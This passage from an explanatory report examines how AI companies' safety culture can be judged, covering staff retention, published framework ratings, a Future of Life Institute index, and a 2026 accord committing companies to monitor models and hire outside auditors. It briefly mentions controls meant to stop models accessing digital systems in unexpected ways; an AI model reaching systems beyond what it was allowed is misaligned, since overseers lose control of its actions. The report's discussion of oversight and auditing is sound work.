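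Newer reporting suggests that money matters even more. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, from August 2026, gives no retention rates, but reports that some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies listed on the stock market. Others cared most about computing power, influence over what the company builds or freedom to choose their own technical approach. A source told Axios that Amodei was worried about people joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. If he was right, a high retention rate in 2026 would be weaker evidence that employees believe the principles than the same rate was in 2025. Anthropic's listing in November makes retention even harder to interpret, because some employees will stay until they can sell all their shares and others will leave once they can afford to.

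Employees can also lose trust without leaving. The research on broken promises found that those who felt let down weren't reliably more likely to quit. Public resignations, such as David Robinson's, give one person's reasons but don't show how many colleagues share them. It would be more useful to compare departure rates for safety staff and other engineers in the same company. Both groups benefit when the share price rises, so pay is a less likely explanation if safety staff start leaving at a higher rate than other engineers after a disputed launch. However, rivals might still be trying to hire safety researchers in particular.

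### Ratings of documents and companies

Outside researchers rarely have access to staff, so they mostly rate what companies publish. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025, and eight scored 10% or less on risk culture. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The chipmaker Nvidia scored highest on risk culture, at 75%. Its framework describes safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk. Anthropic scored 50%, based on compulsory training in information security. Elon Musk's company xAI also scored 50%, partly because it had written that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. A possible survey is weak evidence of a company's culture. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade overall and reported no evidence that the company had a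 meaningful safety team.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can also score too high by writing good documents and ignoring them. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual testing report, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A low score on risk culture means only that the company wrote little about it.

The Future of Life Institute uses a wider range of evidence. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies using public documents, news reports and the companies' own answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. The evidence ends on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face or the pauses that followed.

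One of the 37 indicators concerns whether staff can report safety problems without fear. The experts had evidence from dismissals, lawsuits, leaks and non-disparagement agreements, but no staff surveys. They thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but that the company had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped a former director from criticising Meta. The institute found no public record of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which could mean that staff are content, that they are afraid to speak or that journalists haven't looked. The institute warns that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure.

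The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence for now. Staff could firmly believe in their company's principles and still disagree with that statement.

Employees can use both ratings to see which promises their company has avoided making, but neither rating measures whether staff expect it to keep the promises it has made.

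### What the new auditors could check

Auditors working inside the companies could find out more. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have independent board members oversee the results.

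*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies later agreed on. They will set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the first board review by that date. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

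The accord is about how models behave, and its signatories did not promise to measure what their employees believe. The White House wants controls that ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor might confirm that a company stops every model that fails a test, but staff might still think their leaders would remove the rule if it became too expensive.

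An auditor with access to test results and launch records could calculate most of the figures that outsiders lack, such as how many failed tests reached senior managers, how often someone overruled the internal team and how long repairs took. The auditor could also interview staff in confidence or survey them, as the panels that examined BP and Boeing did. Whether auditors do any of this depends on their contracts. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no standards for what auditors must test, names no auditors and sets no penalties.

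Each company will choose its own auditor. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* presents this as an advantage over government licensing. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish companies that break this public commitment. Auditors may still soften their findings to keep a client. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included a promise to let outside evaluators report without interference.

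Auditors also need staff who are willing to talk to them. Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a republished CNBC report, quotes Balesni as writing that former colleagues are "afraid to speak". OpenAI disputes this, saying that the three broke its rules on sensitive information and that it is committed to working with outside assessors.

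Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but an auditor could learn something from what staff tell her. If they describe failures that nobody had reported inside the company, they probably trust her more than their own managers. If they mention no failures, she should check the test records before concluding that there were none.
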